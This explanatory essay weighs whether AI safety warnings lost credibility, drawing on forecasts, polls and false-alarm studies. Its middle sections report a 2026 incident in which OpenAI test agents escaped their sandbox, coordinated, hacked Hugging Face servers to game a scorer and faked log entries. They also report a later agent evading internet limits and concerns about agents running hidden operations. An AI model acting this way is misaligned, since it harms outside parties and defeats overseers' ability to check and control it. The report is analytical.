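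A later survey asked people at the start of 2025 to forecast that year's AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, those who expected human-level AI before 2030 gave more aggressive benchmark forecasts. This probably made them less accurate on the test of fixing software faults. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the respondents' combined forecast for the end of the year was 88%, while the best model reached 81%, so anyone who forecast a higher score than the group was less accurate. The leading AI companies, however, earned about twice what the respondents had expected.

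## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the revived argument over false alarms

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether AI systems will act against the wishes of the people running them. In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, against the company's wishes and without being told to, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intrusion gave AI safety advocates their best example so far of such behavior, and by September people inside the leading companies were giving warnings more alarming than most of those of 2023. Critics responded that they were crying wolf.

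### What the agents did

An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take many steps by itself, such as running programs and reading the results. In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can attack a given program through a given flaw. OpenAI intended most of them to work alone and without internet access. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and agents stuck on those 198 caused most of what followed.

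Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

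According to early accounts, the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the intruder "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues instead found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents already had a general way to work out the answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked entries, all apparently small trials.

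The second motive is more worrying because an agent that tampers with the scorer and the logs is attacking the tools people use to check on it, which goes beyond stealing the answer to one test.

Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. Some refused to join and called it unethical, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing soon took part. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the intrusion did not improve any agent's score.

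The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then returned to OpenAI's network and had gained control of a research cluster by the time a security alert led staff to investigate on 19 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in three days earlier and reported it to the authorities without knowing who was responsible. After OpenAI acknowledged responsibility, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI restricted access to the research model, and Altman later told reporters that it was permanently out of use.

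OpenAI could have caught the problem sooner. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

The scale of the attack is well established, since Hugging Face separately reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The evidence about motive is weaker. It comes from the agents' written reasoning, in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. They admitted they could not rule out that it had misled them, a particular concern because copies of the same model had joined the attack.

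### Other intrusions, and some pauses

Companies had been worried about AI and hacking for months. In April Anthropic had restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, a more serious concern than the one that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-2. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident.

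The companies then did some of what the pause letter had asked for. For two weeks, OpenAI suspended one kind of training on models it meant to release, and it delayed its largest planned training run. Anthropic suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent in training got round another restriction on internet access, OpenAI paused most work in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

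These pauses were partial, and each company chose its own after something had gone wrong, whereas the Future of Life Institute had wanted the whole industry to stop beforehand. The American government did not want a longer pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country could not pause because China would not. Two members of Congress took a narrower approach and introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut a model down. One of the sponsors gave the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason for the bill, according to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

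### How well the warnings of 2023 fit

The pause letter's complaint that developers could not understand, predict or reliably control their own systems fits OpenAI in July 2026 fairly well. Its agents acted without permission for days, in ways the company had not foreseen. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it showed that loss of control was now possible.

A count of harmless releases would miss an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. Roose's version of the crying-wolf charge was that AI systems keep coming out and the world hasn't ended. Tallinn had said in 2023 that the danger would begin while a company was still training and examining a model, and OpenAI's agents first left each other messages during training.

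AI agents have also become more capable since GPT-4 did badly in ARC's tests. Three years later, agents found previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems and divided the work among themselves.

But no one is known to have died, and OpenAI regained control once its staff understood what was happening. The agents were pursuing a test score in a contest they had misunderstood, and they often got in each other's way. They fell far short of the superhuman AI that Yudkowsky's forecast depends on, and the intrusion was much less serious than the cyberattacks that Clifford said could kill many people.

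OpenAI had also left off protections that it gives its customers. When it later tested the agents with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, they were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It found that its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. The prevention-paradox reply had no such comparison between similar models with and without precautions for the quiet years from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI made the comparison itself, after tuning its monitors with hindsight, so the exact figures are open to some doubt. Still, they suggest that precautions can prevent real harm and that carelessness caused a good part of the trouble in July.

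Whether the intrusion vindicates an earlier warning depends on what that warning claimed. People who feared the next model generation were wrong about it, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were released and replaced without any known incident of this kind. Suppose that one forecaster said every year from 2023 to 2026 that there was a 50% chance of an AI breaking into a company that year without being told to, and another said 25%. Three quiet years followed by an intrusion had a probability of 0.5^4, or about 6%, on the first forecast and 0.75^3 × 0.25, or about 11%, on the second. A listener who had trusted the two equally should now put about 63% of their trust in the second forecaster, because the three quiet years count against the first more than the intrusion counts in the first's favor.

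Someone who warned in 2023 that companies would eventually lose control of a system if they kept going as they were, and gave no date, comes out of it better. The intrusion is some evidence for the larger fear as well, though perhaps not very much. Say that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will one day cause a catastrophe. They might think an intrusion like July's 60% likely in a world heading for one, but still 40% likely in a world where AI stays clumsy and containable, because both would produce accidents. The intrusion should then raise their 10% to

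(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 14%.

One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, drew a much stronger conclusion. She works at METR but was giving her own view. She had expected to find a few agents breaking out separately, and was surprised by their number, their cooperation and their efforts to alter the records. She wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" from the simple cheating of six months before to an AI takeover. She thought that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that it might grow until it controlled the company.

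There is no way to measure halfway to a takeover, so that part of her warning is an informed impression. One reader was alarmed by the possibility of a takeover within six months. After she expanded the post, another understood her to be giving a date only for the first step. Of the less impressed readers, one wondered why OpenAI had not run its tests on isolated machines, and another thought the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task. That may be true, but an agent that is only trying to complete a task can still do damage.

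### Coxon and Hubinger

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had worked for about three years on the early stages of training models, mostly at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that could improve itself, and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported two days later that 100 million people had seen his posts.

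Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue its makers' goals), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave that remark as much prominence as his agreement with Coxon. Amodei did not disown either of them. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

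Coxon's most famous sentence is about what people in the industry believe, so a survey of his former colleagues might show it to be false, but humanity's survival to 2030 would not. Hubinger gave a probability and a period, so his warning can be scored, at least in principle. People began to confuse the two almost at once. Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* attributed Hubinger's figure of more than 10% to Coxon, much as headline writers in 2023 had applied Clifford's date for the models to the deaths they might cause.

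The number was not new, since Hinton had already given 10 to 20% and the forecasters and signatories of 2023 had argued about similar figures. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* made the fair point that a researcher may use 10% to express great uncertainty about something that has never happened, while most people hear it the way they would hear a safety engineer's odds that a plane will crash.

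Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explained why it is hard to hold anyone accountable for such a figure. The usual remedy for vague forecasts is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but this doesn't work for human extinction because nobody would be left to check the forecast. He preferred a new project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems also forecast smaller disasters, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can check those forecasts and may learn something about the larger risks from the results. The project's forecasters gave AI less than a 5% chance of killing around a billion people by 2050, while Hubinger gave at least twice that chance to a worse outcome in less than half the time.

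### Critics who think the warnings are mistaken

Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, accepted that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. He thought the most valuable part of Coxon's posts was what they revealed about the beliefs of people at the two companies. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argued that those people know how to train models but have no special knowledge of how the world works, or of war. He wrote that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to destroy humanity, somebody would still have to explain how it could kill every person, and he had never seen a good explanation.

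This is a serious objection to a forecast of extinction, but a much weaker one to a warning about a disaster that kills millions, and Marcus agreed that AI poses many real risks. He also blamed a decade of "Doomer" talk for making the AI companies richer, arguing that every such warning brings in more investment. He counted the pause letter among the advocates' publicity successes, although he signed it himself. But investors had plenty of other reasons to put money into AI by 2026, including fast-growing revenue, and he offered no way to tell how much of the investment the warnings had attracted.

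The political scientist John Mueller made the historical version of the charge in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), which lists eminent people who had been sure of disaster. Hans Morgenthau, for example, declared in 1979 that the world was heading unstoppably for nuclear war. Mueller found today's alarmists more cagey. He joked that if everyone is alive in ten years, those who put the risk at 10% can announce that they were "90 percent right".

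The joke describes a real weakness, but people who give a probability do lose some credibility when nothing happens. Hubinger gave roughly the same figure as the alarmed forecaster in the earlier example, so he would lose only a little after ten years without extinction. Morgenthau lost far more because he had allowed for no other outcome.

Mueller's history can also support the other side. He approvingly cited a newspaper editorial's claim that societies can restrain a dangerous invention when they decide to, and Coxon and the other advocates were asking for that decision.

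### Critics who think the warnings are marketing

Anthropic was preparing to go public when Hubinger posted his reply, and many people took it for either a blunder or deliberate advertising. Those who saw it as advertising reasoned that a product that might kill everyone must be very powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, made the mildest version of this argument, that a warning can double as a sales pitch. This may be true even of a sincere warning.

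In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) accused the companies of "criti-hype", the term Kapoor and Narayanan had used against the pause letter. He listed years of alarms about jobs, unimaginable risks and loss of control, and wrote that none of it had happened. He also listed failed optimistic predictions, including Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would soon disappear. He complained that the public could no longer tell a catastrophe from a stock market launch.

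His list shows that technology executives are bad at predicting, but it is little evidence of whether Coxon is. It also leaves out the Hugging Face intrusion, less than three months before he wrote, in which a company did lose control of its agents for a time. Jones considers attacks on infrastructure and AI-built biological weapons serious risks, and he wants more regulation. He fears that exaggeration will stop people from taking those risks seriously, and the advocates who worried about a backlash in 2023 would have agreed with him.

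In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball took a position between the two camps. He argued that the industry had imposed its own story on the debate, and that talk of extinction distracted from job losses, stolen work and the power of a few companies. But he thought the people telling the story had come to believe it, so on his account the warnings were mistaken and convenient but not dishonest.

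Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* answered the marketing charge by pointing out that experts with no company to promote are worried too. In a survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. The company heads had also given such warnings before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, and Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI.

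The age of the warnings is strong evidence against the idea that somebody invented them to sell shares. It is not evidence that they are correct, and a belief that someone held honestly in 2015 may still be useful to his company in 2026. Ball had also noted how old the warnings were, though he thought this made the sudden panic odder. Hubinger's reply would also be strange advertising, since it has a senior employee saying that the company's product might kill people and that the company has no plan to prevent it.

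What companies do about the danger is better evidence that their warnings are insincere. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Such lobbying would not prove insincerity, because a company can fear its own technology and still oppose rules that would slow it down.

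Coxon also had money at stake. He had left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares there vested, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reported that when a Stanford professor asked him in November why he had not given them up, he called them "blood money" and said he liked money. After some ridicule, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations. His answer made him look less principled, but it is weak evidence that he was promoting OpenAI, which he had publicly accused of endangering everyone.

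Anthropic's share sale went ahead in November and raised $81 billion. The company was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Coxon spent that day outside its headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on AI that builds its own successors. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports his warning that this process could lead to "potentially highly dangerous" systems by the end of 2027.

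### New warnings with short deadlines

By November several well-known advocates were naming dates closer than any in the famous warnings of 2023. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collected some of them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board in September, said there was a "reasonable chance" of mass deaths or the overthrow of the government within six months. Kokotajlo had moved his forecasts past 2027, but now expected an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves AI, in that year.

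| Who, in 2026 | What they warned of | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, August | Agents able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company | About February 2027 | "Likely" |
| Christiano, autumn | A disaster killing very many people, or the overthrow of the government | About May 2027 | "Reasonable chance" |
| Kokotajlo, autumn | An intelligence explosion | End of 2027 | Expected |
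| Coxon, November | Highly advanced and dangerous AI systems | End of 2027 | "Potentially" |
| Hubinger, September | AI killing all humans | September 2036 | Over 10% |

Mother Jones called Christiano's warning an outlier. Most people in the field who fear such disasters expect them in a few years rather than a few months. The field is also small, and Cotra and Christiano are married to each other, so agreement among a few of its members is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

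The main new evidence was a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, saying competitors could have used it, so outsiders can't check the result. OpenAI later published fuller data about its own work. It found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure, though its staff found AI help valuable enough to use, in many cases, tens of thousands of dollars' worth a day.

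Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that this will turn into an explosion. Recent progress has relied on huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue, and models that score well on tests do not always do as well at real work. Even Cotra said the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

Vague wording makes some of these warnings hard to score. If Christiano's "reasonable chance" means 10%, a listener's trust in him should barely fall if May 2027 passes quietly. If it means 40%, a listener who had trusted him and a sceptic who put the chance at 0.1% equally should cut their trust in him from 50% to about 38%. It would help his listeners if, before May, he said which figure he means.

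## Whether the warnings cost AI safety advocates credibility

Christiano's listeners have heard alarms before, and people who say the advocates cried wolf assume that advocates have already lost much of their credibility through those earlier alarms. The signs of lost credibility would differ by audience. Officials would stop consulting advocates and drop the measures they had asked for. The public would tell pollsters that they worried less or no longer believed the advocates. Researchers and engineers, who can check many of the claims themselves, would lower their own estimates of the danger.

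If the fable is right, enough false alarms will lead to all of this. Psychologists and weather researchers have tested that prediction for decades, with mixed results.

### Electric shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms by threatening volunteers with electric shocks. In the basic version of the experiments in his book *Cry Wolf* (1984), he told them that a shock was coming, cancelled it, and then threatened them again while measuring signs of fear such as heart rate. They were less afraid the second time, and he called this drop in fear the false alarm effect.

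He then let people protect themselves. They heard three successive warnings, A, B and C, and had three minutes to act before the shock was due. Most of those who acted did so as soon as warning A began, so in his next experiment he put people under time pressure. He also tried to restore the credibility of his warnings by explaining why earlier alarms had been false.

These experiments differ greatly from a public debate, because the volunteers faced an immediate threat from a man who controlled the shock machine. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used a gentler task in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. They had a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program, which gave some groups more false alarms than others. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included,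 New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part and that the cry-wolf effect was significant but moderate. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but slightly lowering the rate did not make people noticeably more willing to follow the advice.

In an earlier version of the game, participants followed good advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $6,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was above one in six. Over 60 nights the program recommended salt 42 times, and the temperature fell below freezing on 17 of those nights. Always following the advice on those 42 nights would have cost $42,000, while always ignoring it would have cost 17 × $6,000 = $102,000.

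Other participants, who saw the probability of a freeze instead of the advice, trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions. When the forecasts became less accurate, they salted more often (72% of the time, up from 64%), while those not shown probabilities salted less (58%, down from 63%). This supports advocates who give probabilities with their warnings, since a listener who was told "30%" has less reason to feel deceived if the night is mild.

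But when the chance of a freeze was between 17% and 23%, just high enough to justify salting, people who knew the probability salted less than people who didn't. They may have thought a one-in-five chance was too low to bother with. Listeners could easily respond the same way to Hubinger's "more than 10%," even if they believe him.

Lost trust was also slow to return. People who began with the inaccurate forecasts later rated the accurate ones 2.36 out of 5 for trust, compared with 2.86 among people who began with the accurate ones.

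### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows, but the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used that variation to study tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. The paper estimated that where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado would kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more, other things being equal. It also found that false alarms and short notice affected casualties about equally, so forecasters could not save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms.

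That result is evidence against the view that false alarms do almost no harm. The evidence is indirect, though, because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people took shelter.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, by Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, draws on 804 telephone interviews about 17 events between 2008 and 2010. The researchers called households in counties that had just had a tornado or a warning and asked people what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The regression implies that a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking protective action.

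People did not seem to know how many false alarms they had been getting. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of the areas had a false alarm ratio above 50%. The true ratio predicted what people did, but their impression of it didn't. Trainor and colleagues admitted that their causal explanation was incomplete, and some other feature of those counties could explain the pattern. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and older people were heavily overrepresented.

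*Cry Wolf Effect?*, a later study by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, found no such effect. They ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in the summer of 2016. On average, respondents thought 39% of local warnings were false alarms, but the true share in their counties was about 87%. The true share did not predict whether respondents had taken action. Those who believed the share was higher were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who take shelter remember the times they did so unnecessarily.

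After a false alarm, 58% of the respondents said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow instructions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. Their main feelings were relief and gratitude. Respondents may have flattered themselves in these answers, and with only about a dozen warnings per county, the actual false alarm ratios were imprecise enough that they could hide a modest effect. Still, if false alarms destroyed trust as they do in the fable, we would expect much more distrust in a region where almost nine in ten warnings were false.

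### Why AI warnings are different

Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that a tornado was more likely to kill people in an area with an above-average rate of false alarms. He and Sutter had linked the danger to the area's recent false-alarm rate. This effect depends on repeated warnings. A household in Alabama, for example, hears the same kind of warning from the same weather service year after year, and usually learns within an hour whether it was right.

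AI safety advocates have given far fewer warnings than tornado forecasters, about different dangers and on different timescales. Most of those warnings are unresolved, so listeners can't learn what share are false alarms. That should make the cry-wolf effect weaker. But a forecast of extinction can't earn trust by coming true, while tornadoes strike often enough to renew people's respect for tornado warnings.

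AI warnings have more organised opponents than tornado warnings do. After GPT-5's release, Sacks and Krishnan, both at the White House, said on social media that the AI forecasters had been wrong. People who have never read an AI forecast may therefore hear from somebody else that it failed.

In interviews by Trainor and colleagues, 41% of people defined a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35% defined it as a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them spoke of being lied to. People who trusted their local forecasters also thought false alarms were rarer. If the same is true of AI, the suspicion that companies invent dangers to sell their products may do more damage than any prediction that misses its date, because it leads people to see failed warnings as ones that nobody should have given.

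### The public

In polls, Americans were about as worried about AI in 2025 as in 2023. We would expect worry to have fallen if the quiet years had discredited the warnings with the public. The Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said it did rose from 38% in late 2022, before most people had tried ChatGPT, to 52% in August 2023, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

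YouGov's question is closer to the advocates' main fear. In April 2023, 46% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 43% in the summer of 2025. The figure was as low as 37% in March 2025, so it can change more in a few months than it did over the two years.

By the summer of 2026, the survey that *AI 2027* used still showed no change in concern about AI. That is disappointing for advocates who expected concern to grow, but concern had not fallen either.

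These polls measure worry, which is only loosely connected to trust in the people who warn. Someone can be concerned about AI because of deepfakes or a lost job and still think that Yudkowsky is a crank. AI's everyday problems could even have raised concern while the advocates lost respect. To find out, a pollster would have to ask people every year how much they trust particular scientists or organisations on the dangers of AI, preferably separating academics from company heads.

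Trust in the companies is a partial substitute measure, and it is less favorable to the advocates. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Some of them may have used AI for two years, seen nothing terrible happen, and relaxed, which would roughly fit the crying-wolf charge. But more than two-thirds still had little or no trust, and in another Gallup survey in 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if they slowed development.

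The press also did not agree that GPT-5 had settled the matter. Two weeks after its release, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) in The Atlantic described voices that were growing more panicked and "harder to dismiss".

### Officials

Officials' tone clearly changed. At the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the successor summit in Paris in February 2025, JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

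Three days after the Paris meeting ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The White House gave its verdict on GPT-5 in August.

Most of that sequence happened too early for failed forecasts to have caused it, though an advocate could well conclude from it that officials had stopped listening. When Vance spoke in Paris, GPT-5 was six months away, Clifford's two years had four months left, and Amodei's period was barely half over. GPT-4 had turned out to be harmless, but few of the famous warnings had been about it.

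The new names also made the change look bigger than it was. Britain's institute said it would drop subjects such as bias and concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, the dangers Clifford had talked about. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised to speed up the industry, but it also called for testing frontier models for national-security risks and screening orders of synthetic DNA. Officials who had lost all faith in the biological warnings would have had little reason to include those measures.

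Meanwhile, legislators were writing some of the warnings into law. On 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, California's governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and not punish employees who report safety concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Its examples include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and a model that evades its developer's control. New York's governor signed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in December.

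Between the two California bills, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In their final report, in June 2025, they wrote that the evidence for some of these risks had grown since their draft that March. So at least one official who had rejected the advocates' bill moved towards their position during the supposedly quiet period.

Newsom moved only part of the way toward the advocates' position. SB 53 is considerably weaker than SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to arrange outside audits. The advocates won disclosure, which places little burden on companies, but nothing close to a pause. We would expect this from officials who thought the danger worth watching but not likely enough to justify a large sacrifice, though it might also mean that officials only partly believed the advocates.

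There are simpler explanations for Washington's change of direction: a new administration that disliked regulation, fear of losing to China (which DeepSeek had sharpened a few weeks before Paris), and heavy lobbying by a wealthy industry. California's legislators had heard the same warnings and seen the same lack of disaster, yet they passed a law while Washington resisted one. If failed warnings were the main cause, they should have had more effect in Sacramento. The comparison is rough, because Democrats run California and were always more willing to regulate.

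Congress did not simply follow the White House, either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Many senators were thinking of child safety, musicians' rights or the powers of their own states, so the vote is weak evidence of whether they believed AI could cause human extinction. But it left states able to enforce laws like SB 53.

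The Hugging Face intrusion was a better test, because it came after three years in which officials could have grown tired of warnings. They did not ignore it. A sponsor of the Kill Switch Act cited it, and when the Treasury secretary ruled out a pause, he cited China as the reason, not the advocates' record.

### Researchers and engineers

Reid Hoffman said in September 2023 that the pause letter damaged its backers' standing with AI developers. If so, the damage didn't last. By the summer of 2026, employees of the leading companies were signing a letter of their own, and when Coxon resigned from Anthropic, its head of alignment research publicly agreed with him. Some of these people had joined the companies because they were already worried, so they are a poor sample of engineers in general.

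Broader surveys give no sign that most researchers have come to think the danger imaginary. The research group AI Impacts asked thousands of machine-learning researchers how likely advanced AI was to lead to human extinction or something as bad. The median answer was 5% in 2022 and again in late 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, as did over half in the survey that Astral Codex Ten cited against the marketing charge. The surveys had different samples and wordings, so the differences between their results aren't evidence that concern rose.

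Researchers can share a fear without respecting its loudest advocates. One who puts the risk at 5% may find Yudkowsky's certainty embarrassing, and Toner feared that forecasts of a very early AGI would discredit people who had never made them. But the most easily identified technical critics do not fit the fable of crying wolf. Narayanan and Kapoor attacked the pause letter within days of its publication, so they never trusted the alarm enough to lose faith in it. Gary Marcus signed the letter and still wants much more work on AI safety, but he complains that the advocates have made the danger worse.

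### Marcus's own goal

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argued that people who wanted to slow AI down hurt their own cause by announcing that AGI was nearly here. He wrote that they gave the companies free publicity, which carried extra weight because they seemed independent of the firms, and that they persuaded the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival.

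Marcus's example is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In his account, Amodei resisted the use of his company's AI for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in control. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, then turned to Altman, who signed a weaker contract. Marcus suspected that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype. He argued that governments would now use unreliable systems in war, which could kill thousands or millions of people. He also argued that when AGI did arrive, people might ignore warnings about it because they had heard too many false alarms.

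Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, supported part of this in February 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind raise money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, but Tallinn's investments also fit a pattern in which people who feared AGI helped to found or fund several of the companies now racing to build it.

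Those events, however, came years before the warnings of 2023. By the time the pause letter appeared, ChatGPT had an enormous audience and Microsoft had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. The excitement began before the warnings, though they may have added to it.

The claim about governments is also partly right. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China did. Its members had evidently heard that AGI was possible and would be decisive, and concluded that America should hurry. Advocates had hoped that officials who believed AI was powerful would also believe it was dangerous, but officials can easily accept the power and ignore the danger.

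Casey Mock, whose essay prompted Marcus to write his, thinks the advocates should have expected this. He complained that they treat politicians as game pieces who respond sensibly to careful arguments, and have no way to account for bad faith, impulsiveness or personal feuds. This is a good criticism of anyone who expected alarm to make a government cautious. His other claim, that the advocates' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception", is much too strong. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the more worried experts predicted the pace of AI progress better than the calmer superforecasters did, though both groups underestimated it.

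American officials did not need to believe AGI was imminent to race China, which is a problem for Marcus's account. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In August 2025 White House advisers declared that the idea of imminent AGI was wrong, yet the administration kept trying to beat China. Marcus also offered no evidence of what Hegseth had read or whom he believed. A defence secretary might want a useful model on his own terms even if he expected it never to improve.

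The advocates' influence is also hard to separate from that of the companies' own boasts. Altman, who has a larger audience than any non-profit, wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that AGI talk, whoever it comes from, gives governments an excuse to do nothing and makes the race look inevitable, since if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. Marcus feared that the same talk had made governments too eager for the technology. Both may be true of different governments, but if AGI talk can explain both eagerness and inaction, its effect is hard to test.

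Marcus also argued that melodrama about the future draws attention away from present harms such as cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. Those readers became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Experiments with headlines can't show how journalists or legislators divide their time, and distraction would do more damage there. But the results suggest that ordinary readers can worry about both, and that the warnings still alarmed people who read them.

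He fears that people won't believe the alarm when AGI arrives, and nobody can check that yet. The reaction to the Hugging Face intrusion is slight evidence against it, since a hundred million people saw Coxon's posts within days, even after more than three years of warnings. But people can notice a warning without acting on it. Participants in the road-salting game also considered the computer's advice, and most of them stopped taking it once it began to cost them money.

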